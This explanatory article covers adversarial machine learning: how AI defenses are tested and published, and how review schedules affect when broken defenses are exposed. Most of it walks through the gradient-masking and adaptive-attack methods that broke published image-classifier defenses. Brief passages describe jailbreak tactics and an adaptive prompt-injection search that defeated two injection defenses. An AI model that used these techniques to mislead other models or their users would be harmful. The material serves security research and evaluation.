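# How conference timelines and review norms affect how long published AI defenses last

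## How defenses are tested and published

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make AI models fail and how developers can stop them. Early work in the 2000s concerned spam filters. From 2013 the field focused mainly on image classifiers, and in recent years much of the work has moved to language models, such as those behind chatbots. A defense is a method meant to keep a model behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

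Researchers mostly publish defenses as conference papers, together with their own measurements of how well the method resists attack. Other researchers then try to break the defense, and they often succeed. NIST describes a history of defenses that their authors tested against weak attackers and that were "subsequently broken by more powerful attacks". Between publication and the break, readers may rely on a method that does not work. This delay comes partly from the difficulty of finding the attack, and may also come from the way conferences schedule, review and correct papers. Separating these two causes requires careful definitions.

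### Attacks on images and on language models

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and returns a label. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which altered a photograph by adding a pattern too faint to see. GoogLeNet, a Google classifier, labeled the photograph "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, reprints the picture with both labels.

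To make the pattern, the attacker computes whether a small increase in each number in the picture would raise or lower the model's error (this slope is the gradient), then moves every number by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a model that multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m* and every input moves by ε, the total can move by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

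Researchers set a pixel limit on how much an attacker can change an image. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, a test set of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can move every value at once by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. In the simple adding-up model, moving all of them by 8/255 has the same effect as moving about 96 of them across their whole range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted 8/255 for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs, because changes this small should leave the true label as it was. The limit is still in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard under it.

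Most image defenses follow one of three approaches, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Defenders train the model to label adversarial examples correctly, add a separate classifier that detects and rejects them, or clean the image before it reaches the model.

Language models pose a different problem because they can often produce content that their developers forbid, such as help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce such content anyway. Some users ask the model to play a character without scruples. Others put the request into a code or an uncommon language that the safety training did not cover, or start with harmless questions and escalate over a long conversation.

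The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. Someone else hides instructions in data that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and gives the example of an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker's inbox. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

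### What a test measures

A defense is broken when someone publicly demonstrates that it fails within its stated threat model. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they are trying to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no restrictions could paint over the picture. It holds attackers to the same threat model. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be well worth publishing, but it does not break the defense.

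The results of testing a defense depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's probabilities or just a label or text. Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle that dates from 1880s cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. A defense that really resists white-box attackers will also resist black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

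How much computing power to allow the attacker is more debatable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) allow a great deal in *The Attacker Moves Second*, arguing that a defense is not truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it by running for 24 hours. A company that only wants to make attacks expensive might reasonably also consider how much an attack costs.

The usual score for image classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. Strictly, a picture should count only if no permitted change can fool the model. Nobody can check every permitted change to a picture made of 3,072 numbers, and the exact calculation is intractable even for very small networks. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the pictures that the model still labels correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack fools the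 model on 40 pictures out of 100, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that figure. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial examples and reduced its error rate under their own one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a real improvement against that attack, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy against a stronger one.

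For language models, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result, so a low number favors the defense. This measure has the same weakness as robust accuracy, and it also depends on which forbidden requests the testers chose. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's testing method.

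Any such score therefore partly measures the attack. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defense, such as a list of known jailbreaks or a published algorithm at its default settings. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense. A defense that stops nearly all static attacks can fail against nearly all adaptive ones. Prompt Sandwiching, a defense against prompt injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Spotlighting, another, uses special markers to separate the text the model should trust from the rest. Nasr and colleagues tested both against the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI assistants, and saw attack success rates as low as 1%. They then ran a search in which a language model repeatedly varied the injected text, guided by the results of earlier attempts.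 Success rose above 95% against both defenses. One successful injection presented the malicious steps as something the assistant had to finish before it could do the user's task, so repeating the task does not help against it.

This lesson predates 2025. In 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, which examined an image defense, warned that stopping one sub-optimal attack does not mean stopping the others.

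### From preprint to proceedings

A defense often becomes public before any reviewer has approved it, because authors can post a preprint, a free copy of the paper, on a server such as arXiv. Conferences allow this even though they review papers anonymously. For example, the official template of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a setting for preprints that show the authors' names.

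The authors also submit the paper to a conference. Reviewers write reviews, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers confer with the senior researcher in charge of the paper before the conference accepts or rejects it. If the paper is accepted, the authors send in a final version and present the work at the meeting, and the conference publishes the paper in its proceedings, the permanent collection. The process takes months. NeurIPS, for example, closed submissions in early May 2026 for a meeting in December.

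Machine-learning and security conferences handle this sequence differently. ICLR, a machine-learning conference with one submission deadline a year, posts reviews online before deciding whether to accept a paper. Authors may revise the paper in response, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. A researcher who has already broken a submitted defense can therefore tell the reviewers before the decision. Not every machine-learning conference is this open, since NeurIPS requires its reviewers to keep submissions confidential.

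The big security conferences also keep submissions confidential, so an outsider can attack a defense during review only if its authors have released it themselves. USENIX takes papers for its Security Symposium in two rounds a year, rejects some early, and gives authors a week to reply. It can accept a paper on condition that a supervising reviewer, or "shepherd", approves small changes. Authors must submit their code and data with the paper or explain why they cannot, and USENIX tells those working on machine learning security to state a threat model. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepts or rejects papers with nothing in between, and allows new material in the reply only where reviewers have asked for it. Rejected authors must wait a year from the original submission before they try there again. Each accepted paper carries a short public statement of why the committee accepted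 it and what concerns remained, which could include an attack missing from a defense's evaluation.

Some security conferences have also offered a "major revision" decision, which gives authors time for substantial further work, such as running an attack the reviewers want to see. USENIX dropped this option starting with the 2026 symposium, leaving at most two weeks of shepherding. AsiaCCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* still includes a deadline for major revisions from its first round.

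Some conferences publish papers before they meet. The IEEE symposium publishes papers as soon as it has the final versions, and USENIX releases its first-round papers months before the August event unless the authors ask for a delay. A paper can therefore have half a dozen dates, several of which could be taken as its publication date.

### Measuring a lifespan

The lifespan of a defense is the time from a starting date to its first public break. A defense broken by an attack within its threat model had the weakness on the day it appeared, so its lifespan measures how long it took someone to demonstrate the weakness, not how long the defense worked.

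In a hypothetical case, a team posts a preprint of its defense on June 1. A conference accepts the paper on September 20. Another group posts an attack on November 10 that breaks the defense, and the conference opens on December 5.

| Starting date | Lifespan at the break on November 10 |
|---|---|
| Preprint, June 1 | 162 days |
| Acceptance, September 20 | 51 days |
| Conference, December 5 | −25 days |

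All of these figures are valid. Counting from the preprint measures how long the method was public before anyone refuted it, and counting from acceptance measures how long it went unrefuted after reviewers approved it. The negative figure means that the team presented its defense 25 days after someone had broken it.

The conference's calendar determines the distances between the rows, regardless of how good the defense is. USENIX will announce its second-round decisions for the 2027 symposium 154 days after its first-round ones, and all the papers go to the same meeting. If one defense from each round lasted equally long after acceptance, their lifespans measured from the conference would therefore differ by 154 days. The preprint date is closest to when attackers could start work, but not every team posts a preprint, and some post one only after acceptance. A lifespan also omits how far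 robust accuracy fell. An attack that lowers it from 60% to 55% and one that lowers it to zero both refute the published figure, but the second is a much more serious failure of the defense.

The lifespan of a defense that nobody has attacked is unknown. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", meaning that to establish it one would have to show that no attack succeeds. Three years without a published break could mean that good attackers tried and failed, or equally that nobody tried.

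It seems common for nobody to try to break a published defense. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. Their filter was deliberately loose, but 211 of the papers definitely proposed one, had public code and differed from each other in design. They could point to just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Some of the others may be sound, and many are close variants of defenses that somebody has tested. But researchers seldom consider breaking a single defense enough for a paper, so attackers have reason to be selective. A defense with no known break is most accurately listed as "no public break" as of a given date, with a note of who tried to break it, if anyone did.

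## How long image-classifier defenses lasted

Attackers have revisited published image defenses often enough to leave a dated record, which starts with one defense that two researchers broke in 2016. Most of the later breaks come from larger studies in which a single team broke several defenses. Every defense in a study gets the same break date, whatever its age, so the interval between publication and break depends partly on when the study was done.

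### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They posted the paper in November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. The method changes only how a classifier learns. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts raw scores called logits into probabilities. For logits *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, class *i* gets the probability

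exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ/*T*)]

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together, and a low one pushes the largest toward 1.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, *T*, and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. It might give a handwritten digit an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1. A second network learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and the defender then uses it with the temperature set to 1. During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by *T*, so the network learns to make them large. At temperature 1 they are no longer scaled down, and if *T* was 100 they are on the order of a hundred times the normal size. The winning class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, which hardly changes when a pixel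 does, so the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until the network gives the label the attacker wants. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

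*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* broke the defense in July 2016. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, took the same attack, divided the logits by *T* before computing the gradient, and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST digits and changed 36 pixels on average, while the original attack allowed up to 112. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned it to distilled networks, so these results don't prove that distillation makes a network weaker, but they give no sign that it helps.

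On July 19 of the same year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that their method also stopped the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. New evidence for the defense and a break of it were both available that month. The two results are compatible because the one-step attack was static and Carlini and Wagner's was adaptive. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. Defensive distillation had lasted eight months from its preprint and two from the symposium.

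### Ten detectors

By 2017 many defenders had given up on labeling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on detectors. They posted their results in May 2017 and presented them that November at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. All seven papers had come out within about a year before the attack, so none of the detectors lasted much longer than a year and some must have lasted only months.

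One of the detectors adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten digits of MNIST and trains the network to put adversarial examples in it. The detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the eleven-class network directly and succeeded every time. The average straight-line distance between the pixel values of an adversarial image and its original was 2.05 for an unprotected network and 2.26 for the protected one, so the defense forced the attacker to make changes about 10% larger.

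Five of the ten methods gave no added robustness against an attacker who knew the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six of the ten also did much worse than their authors believed against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner showed this using only a stronger static attack they had published in August 2016.

Some of the failures they found don't count as breaks. The eleven-class detector did badly on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40% of normal pictures. But the paper that proposed it made no claims about CIFAR-10, so only the MNIST result refutes it.

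### The ICLR 2018 defenses

The best-known case is from ICLR 2018, which closed submissions on October 27, 2017, announced its decisions on January 29, 2018, and opened in Vancouver on April 30. On February 1, three days after the decisions and 88 days before the conference opened, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which broke most of the defenses that ICLR had accepted.

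ICLR reviews papers in the open, so attackers could have started in the autumn. The 97 days from the submission deadline to the break are therefore a better guide to how long they had than the three days from acceptance to the break. The three days do show that existing expertise was enough to find the weaknesses when the conference approved the papers.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses that claimed to resist white-box attackers but were not "certified", meaning backed by a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, as defensive distillation had. Gradient masking hides the slope that attack algorithms follow but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye's team recovered a usable slope by approximating the parts of the defense that hid it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the threat model of each original paper.

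Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attacker has no slope to follow. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. In their tests, adversarial training alone kept close to 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

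Another defense resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position within a larger frame. Its authors' strongest attack left the model 32.8% accurate on ImageNet pictures it had originally labeled correctly. They called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of those choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

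Two of the nine defenses cleaned the picture before classifying it, an approach known as purification. PixelDefend uses a model of normal pictures to make each input more probable. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attack reduced that to 9%. Defense-GAN, which works on a similar principle, was the one defense that was only partly broken. It didn't work well enough on CIFAR-10 to be worth attacking there, and on MNIST the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

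The remaining two defenses held up. The adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A variant, cascade adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual limit on pixel changes, and the attackers couldn't substantially lower that figure.

Different versions of the attack paper give different totals, which still causes confusion when people cite it:

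- In the abstract of February 1, 2018, Athalye and colleagues described their study as covering all the defenses accepted to ICLR 2018. They counted eight, found gradient masking in seven, and said they had broken all seven.
- A later version narrowed the description to uncertified white-box defenses and reclassified one break, Defense-GAN, as partial. Athalye and colleagues still gave the total as eight in that version's abstract but as nine in its conclusion.
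- The version published at ICML, another of the main machine-learning conferences, in July 2018 added cascade adversarial training. This gives the final count of nine defenses, seven with masked gradients, six fully broken and one partly.

The nine were only some of the year's defense papers. Athalye and colleagues put the total at thirteen in the slides for their conference talk. Their published paper names three that they left out, two certified defenses and one that claimed only black-box robustness. It is also debatable whether one of the nine counts as a defense. The researchers who proposed it as a way to detect adversarial examples told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defense, although they had tested it against an adaptive attack of their own. Without it, six of the remaining eight masked gradients, and five of the eight were fully broken.

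### Adversarial logit pairing

The next prominent break was of a defense released as a preprint, outside any conference schedule. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018) extended adversarial training by encouraging the model to produce similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. It reported the best results to date on ImageNet against white-box and black-box attacks. This was notable because researchers had found adversarial training difficult at that scale.

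In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested adversarial logit pairing in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They used the defense's own threat model, a white-box attacker who tries to force a particular wrong label. Under attack, the model labeled only 0.6% of the pictures correctly, four months after the defense appeared as a preprint.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

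After the ICLR 2018 result, defenders tested their methods more seriously. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defenses whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Newer defenses were still not much harder to break, which suggests that poor testing was not the whole problem.

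Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, and circumvented all of them. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. They picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate among all defenses, but they did not drop any that withstood their attacks. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

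Carlini (2020) noted in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a February 20, 2020 blog post accompanying the paper, that only three of the thirteen papers lacked a real adaptive attack. The other ten teams had tried to break their own methods and failed.

Some of the drops were as severe as any in 2018. A defense called *k*-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero to make the gradient useless. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. Another defense trained many classifiers on different yes-or-no questions and combined their answers using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. Its accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. A third, which trained a group of models to disagree on the wrong answers, fell from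 48.4% to zero at a much stricter pixel limit.

Other defenses added very little to a model that was already fairly robust. Mixup inference is a test-time defense, which means that when the model classifies a picture, it blends the input with several other pictures and averages the results. The paper reported about 57% accuracy against its own adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained model without the blending. Under the new attack the defended model scored 43.9%, which reduced the gain from more than 14 percentage points to 1.4.

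Asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class, is the most sympathetic case. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack and wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right". The original adaptive attack had a small flaw in its objective, and fixing it lowered the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37% and of another from 30% to 11%. These results refute the published claims, but the first version kept a good part of its robustness.

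Purification failed again too. The thirteen included ME-Net, which discards pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, and the robust sparse Fourier transform, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The Fourier transform paper claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST even if an attacker altered 55 pixels. That claim should have looked suspicious, since earlier work had shown that altering 25 pixels can be enough to change what a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense by altering a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a model with no defense.

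### The intervals compared

The table lists the main cases from 2015 to 2020. Figures are robust accuracy unless noted otherwise. They are comparable only within a row, because the datasets and the permitted changes to the images differ between rows.

| Defense | Venue | Claimed | Measured in the break | Date of break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | IEEE symposium, May 2016 | 0.45% attack success (MNIST) | 96.4% attack success | July 2016 | 8 months from preprint; 2 months from conference |
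| Ten detectors | Seven papers, 2016–2017 | Detection of adversarial examples | No gain for five, slight for three, simple datasets only for two | May 2017 | About a year or less from publication |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | ICLR 2018 | 80% | 30% | February 1, 2018 | 3 days from acceptance; −88 days from conference |
| Random resizing and padding | ICLR 2018 | 32.8% | 0% | February 1, 2018 | Same |
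| PixelDefend | ICLR 2018 | 46% | 9% | February 1, 2018 | Same |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Preprint, March 2018 | Best reported on ImageNet | 0.6% | July 2018 | 4 months from preprint |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | NeurIPS, December 2018 | Over 75% with 55 pixels altered | Median of 14.8 altered pixels enough to fool it | February 2020 | 14 months from conference |
| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | ICML, June 2019 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected in 2020 | July 2019 (first break) | About 1 month from conference |
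| Ensemble diversity | ICML, June 2019 | 48.4% | 0% | February 2020 | 8 months from conference |
| Error-correcting codes | NeurIPS, December 2019 | 57% | Under 5% | February 2020 | 2 months from conference |
| *k*-winners-take-all | ICLR, April 2020 | 50% | 0.16% | February 2020 | −2 months from conference |
| Mixup inference | ICLR, April 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% | February 2020 | −2 months from conference |

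Using the date of a large study can overstate a defense's lifespan. The Odds are Odd, a detector, was one of the thirteen, but Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in July 2019. Using the 2020 date in the detector's row would have added seven months to its lifespan.

The intervals are also a poor measure of how hard each defense was to break. The sparse Fourier defense has the longest interval in the table, fourteen months, but it was among the easiest of the thirteen to break. Its authors hadn't tried an adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it by running a well-known attack on the whole system, including the compression step, with no further changes. It lasted that long mainly because nobody had published such a test before. *k*-winners-take-all took more thought to break, but its interval is negative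 because its conference came after the break.

Carlini wrote that the four researchers spent two months on all thirteen defenses, an average of less than five days each. They also found that they could build every attack from tools already in the literature. So for most of the time between publication and break, probably no capable attacker was working on these defenses. Others may have tried and failed without publishing, but many of the attacks were simple enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole group.

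Carlini or Anish Athalye is an author of every break in the table except the July 2019 attack by Hosseini and colleagues. When so few people produce most of the published breaks, how long a defense lasts depends heavily on when they get round to attacking it.

The conference calendar still affects whether audiences hear about defenses that have already been broken. Five of the thirteen defenses were on the ICLR 2020 program, and, as in 2018, the breaks were public before the meeting. The ICLR cases are the clearest evidence that acceptance and presentation can lag behind what attackers know, but they don't by themselves show that a faster conference would have caught the problem.

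Image attacks still worked in 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., May 2026) showed that standard techniques, some a decade old, could make commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread altered images.

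## Why the authors' own tests missed the attacks

Most of the thirteen teams in the 2020 study had tried to break their own defenses, but their attacks usually failed because of how they searched for adversarial examples. Most image attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, and many defenses make that gradient unreliable, often without their designers realizing it.

### How a gradient attack works

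The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. PGD then changes the picture in small steps that raise the loss (despite the "descent" in its name). Tramèr and colleagues write out the method, and under the usual pixel limit each step is

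*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

where

- *x*ᵢ is the picture after *i* steps, starting from *x*₀, a random picture within the pixel limit ε of the original;
- *y* is the correct label, and *L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*) is the loss;
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list with one slope for each color value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises;
- sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0;
- α is the step size;
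- Proj takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit.

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single PGD step from the original picture, with the step size α equal to the limit ε. PGD usually takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope of the loss after each one, so it can follow the loss as it curves. With a limit of 8/255, it generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, according to the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, although some attacks have needed a million.

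A gradient-based attack fails if every gradient is zero, because the image never changes, or if the gradients are mostly noise, because the steps largely cancel out. The defender then records a high robust accuracy even if adversarial examples still exist.

### Three kinds of masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues sorted the masked gradients they found among the ICLR 2018 defenses into three kinds and gave a remedy for each.

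A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a defense rounds every color value to one of eight evenly spaced levels before classifying the picture. On the scale from 0 to 255, two neighboring levels are roughly 36 and 73, so 49, 50 and 51 all round to 36. The classifier receives the same number each time, so the loss doesn't change and the slope is zero. The same is true of almost every other value in the picture, so PGD stays where it started.

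The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the model forward and ignoring it when computing the slope. The attacker uses the classifier's slope at the rounded picture as the slope for the original, which is reasonable because the two pictures look much alike. Suppose this slope is positive for our value of 50. With a step size of 2, PGD moves the value to 52, 54 and then 56, which is past the midpoint between two levels, 54.6, so it now rounds to 73. Changing the value by 6 has therefore changed the classifier's input by more than 36.

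The attacker can't move every value to a different rounded level. With a limit of 8, a value of 40 still rounds to 36. If the values are spread evenly, about 22% are close enough to a midpoint for the attacker to push them over it in the direction that helps the attack. Each of those values jumps by 36.4, so the average change across the picture is 8, the same as with no defense. In the simple adding-up model, the rounding therefore gives no protection on average and only hides the slope.

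An ICLR 2018 paper, "Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations", tested real defenses of this type, including coarser color levels and JPEG compression. Its strongest transformations kept ImageNet accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero by using the identity trick, and averaging where a transformation was random.

The general method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The substitute doesn't have to be the identity function. For thermometer encoding, the attack replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp. But the substitute should appear only in the slope calculation. When it was also used to run the model forward, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

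Gradients can also shatter by accident. The error-correcting-code defense from the 2020 study contained a logarithm and an exponential that should have canceled out, but limited numerical precision made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed both operations and changed the loss, which was enough to bring accuracy below 20%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients even in undefended ballot classifiers when they were so confident that rounding erased the remaining digits.

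A *stochastic* gradient comes from a defense that makes random choices each time it classifies a picture. The slope for one set of choices may be useless for the next. The remedy is to average:

(1/*n*) · [∇*L*(*t*₁(*x*), *y*) + … + ∇*L*(*t*ₙ(*x*), *y*)]

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are *n* independent draws of the random change. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off parts of the network at random, shows how little averaging an attacker may need. Its authors tested it by taking a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at every step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and brought its accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 0%.

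Averaging slopes can also help attackers when a defense isn't random. *k*-winners-take-all breaks the loss into tiny plateaus, so the slope at one point is correct but describes almost none of the surrounding area. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the slopes at 20,000 random points near the image.

*Vanishing* and *exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a long series of computations, such as cleaning a picture in many passes. The overall slope is the product of the slopes of the steps. Fifty steps with a slope of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵ and fifty with a slope of 2 give about 10¹⁵, neither of which is much use to an attacker.

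Attackers can use reparameterization to get around a cleaning step *g* that involves a long chain of computation. Instead of changing the picture *x* directly, the attacker writes it as *x* = *h*(*z*) and searches over *z*, choosing *h* so that it produces only pictures that *g* would leave alone. Then *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and the long chain drops out of the calculation. Athalye and colleagues tried this against Defense-GAN and found adversarial examples that a perfect cleaner would not have altered, but the real cleaner was imperfect and altered them. They had to fall back on a substitute gradient, which gave them a 45% success rate.

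Defenses that rely on long computations are still hard to test. DiffPure, a 2022 defense, cleans a picture in dozens of steps with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Computing the full gradient took too much memory, so DiffPure's authors used an approximation, which later researchers found to be flawed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed an attack with a better approximation. *ADBM* (2024) then argued that this attack didn't compute the full gradient either, and that a rival attack computed it but used too few steps or too few random samples.

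### Attacks with the wrong goal

Accurate gradients don't help an attack that optimizes the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenders had tested with a loss that could increase without bringing the attack closer to success.

One version of asymmetrical adversarial training, the defense Tramèr's team had expected to survive, classifies a picture and then uses the detector for the predicted class to decide whether to accept it, so an attacker has to fool only that one detector. The defenders' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted much of the small change it could make to the picture. Tramèr's team instead picked one wrong class at a time and targeted only its detector.

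The Odds are Odd proposes a detector that flags images with unusual confidence or unusual sensitivity to noise. Standard attacks produce the images it flags. PGD makes the model overconfident, and attacks that seek the smallest possible change stop where a little noise can change the label back. Tramèr's team chose an ordinary image from another class and made the adversarial image match its logits, averaging over the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting images. Fixing the gradients would not have been enough in either case.

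### The warning signs

An attack that has every option available to another attack should always do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues base a set of checks on this in their guidelines. The table lists the main checks and what each one can miss.

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD should beat the one-step attack | PGD is getting stuck | Defenses that mislead both |
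| Success should rise with the pixel limit and reach 100% with no limit | The attack is malfunctioning | Slopes that work for large changes but not small ones |
| Gradient attacks should beat black-box attacks | Gradient masking | Randomized defenses, which also defeat most black-box attacks |
| Gradient attacks should beat adversarial examples copied from a similar model | Gradient masking | Many false claims below about 50% accuracy, since copied examples usually work less than half the time |
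| Hundreds of thousands of random changes should find nothing that PGD missed | PGD is failing | Adversarial examples too rare to hit by chance |
| Doubling the number of steps should make no difference | The attack stopped too early | An attack that is stuck or has the wrong goal |

These checks would have caught many failures. Athalye and colleagues found at least one warning sign in every gradient-masking defense they knew of, and sometimes it was already in the defenders' own paper. The thermometer-encoding paper, for example, reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model, even though the white-box attacker knew far more.

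Authors can misread signs that their attack is too weak. A graph in the error-correcting-code paper showed nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every color value by half its range. Changes that large can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the authors presented this graph as evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the allowed changes grew.

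Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, doesn't meet all of them.

### Later diagnostic tests

Two years later, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, concluded that researchers had mostly neglected the guidelines because they were hard to apply. Their evidence was the thirteen defenses broken in 2020, though at least one of those predated the guidelines. They developed six indicators that automatically check an attack for problems as it runs. For example, one detects missing or zero gradients, another detects a loss that jumps around under tiny random changes, and a third checks whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped.

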